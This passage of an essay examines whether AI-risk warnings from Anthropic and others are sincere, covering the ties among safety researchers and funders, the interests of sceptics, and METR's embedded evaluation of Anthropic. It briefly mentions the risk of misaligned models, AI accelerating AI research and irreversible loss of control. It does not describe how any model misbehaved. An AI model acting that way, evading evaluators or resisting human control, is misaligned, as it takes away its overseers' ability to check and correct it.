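Events after the September warnings give Alexander's third reason some support. Newton reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and called OpenAI's handling of it "reckless", and the consumers' antitrust lawsuit soon followed. A public relations department trying to win over politicians and customers would probably not have wanted either outcome.

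But Anthropic's share sale still succeeded two months later, so the warnings can't have been very bad for business. Companies also adopt foolish strategies, and a plan can tempt one executive even if it harms the firm. Alexander's argument counts most against a deliberate conspiracy. It has little force against Karpf, who thinks no conspiracy is needed because sincere people drift towards conclusions that suit them.

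### A small world

Many of the people who warn about AI know each other, share funders or have worked together, so their warnings are less independent than they appear. In his 2015 post, Altman thanked Amodei for comments on drafts. Amodei and Christiano were the first two members of OpenAI's safety team. METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic later chose as its embedded evaluator, began as a team inside the research organisation that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI.

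Some funders of AI safety work also have ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky took part in the 2013 discussion with Amodei and went on to run Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that has paid for much AI safety work, including some of AI Impacts' surveys. He later joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, invested in Anthropic in 2021, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also finances AI safety groups.

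Alexander is part of this world. The 2022 survey's acknowledgements thank him, under his legal name, Scott Siskind, along with other colleagues and friends. He also wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, one of the former insiders he cites. These ties don't show that anyone distorted a result, and Grace answered a similar complaint about funding by noting that she had written at length about the arguments against extinction risk. Still, ten people who formed their views in the same discussions provide only about as much evidence as perhaps two or three independent sources.

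Hinton's and Bengio's views carry more weight here because they built their careers outside this circle and became alarmed late. Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject before AI Impacts surveyed them are also fairly independent, although their answers are less informed.

Sharp calls the AI industry an "echo chamber", and shared assumptions can go unchallenged in one. But people in the industry also attack each other in public. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports, for example, that Christiano, who left OpenAI, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. That warning does little to promote OpenAI or Amodei's company.

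### Sceptics with something to sell

When Alexander reports that LeCun isn't worried, he adds that LeCun runs his own AI company. He is inviting readers to discount LeCun's claim because of his interests, yet he objects when critics do the same to Amodei, and the same test should apply to LeCun and Amodei.

LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, so it benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. It would also suffer if fear of AI led to strict rules. But neither LeCun nor Amodei seems to have invented his views to suit his company, since each was arguing for them years before he founded it. LeCun's early statements are a little less convincing than those Amodei made as a biophysicist, because LeCun was working for Meta, which had its own interest in a relaxed attitude to AI.

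Investors who call the danger exaggerated have interests at stake, much as companies that announce it do. Suppose a venture firm such as Andreessen Horowitz would be 90 percent likely to dismiss the danger if it were imaginary and 80 percent likely if it were real. Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that the danger was real should lower that estimate only to about 18 percent after hearing the firm dismiss it.

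Interested parties may also have amplified the backlash that followed Coxon's resignation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. He concedes that safety groups are well funded too and deserve scepticism. Johnston also has a stake, since he runs The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies.

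Almost everyone in the debate sells or campaigns for something. Bode's article opens by asking for paid subscriptions, and Newton discloses at the top of his column that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Disclosing an interest doesn't remove it, but it lets readers allow for it. A speaker's track record is a better guide than their motives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had underestimated the pace of progress.

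### Checks from outside the companies

Independent testing can reduce the need to trust anyone's motives. Amodei's first reason for a slowdown was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. That claim makes Anthropic's products sound powerful, and outsiders could not check it. In a November 2026 assessment based on Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

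METR's estimate is rough. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and it guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the increase. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario that some of them wrote. Their reputations would gain if that scenario came true, so their reading needs more caution than METR's figure.

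METR also concluded that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration. A company simply hyping its technology would have overstated it, but Anthropic had a reason to play it down in that report, because its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The same fact can help a company with investors and burden it under its own rules, so knowing that a company has interests doesn't always tell you which way it will lean.

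Readers of METR's assessment still have to trust METR, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who considers METR "not meaningfully independent", too thinly staffed, and reliant on access that Anthropic can withdraw at any time. Karpf predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's backers instead pay the evaluators as well as the engineers, he argues, the evaluators will depend on those backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

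The terms that Anthropic announced in October partly address this concern. Six METR staff have employee-like access, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In a review that month, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but it called Anthropic's own report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably have been gentler, though mild criticism would also help it look independent. A harder test will come if METR's findings ever give Anthropic a reason to delay a profitable model.

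On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

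The same organisation was responsible for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed in 2023. It says that reducing the risk should be "a global priority". If talk of extinction were a sales campaign for Anthropic, one of the main groups promoting that talk would not have tried to embarrass the company just before its share sale.

The signers disagree about how dangerous AI is. The physicist Max Tegmark has campaigned for years about the risk of losing control of AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that AI might not be so dangerous, and Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) replies to those arguments. Other signers want AI to develop faster and may simply enjoy seeing Anthropic criticised. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what the signer believes, but anyone can check the complaint about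 the dropped commitments by comparing the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy.
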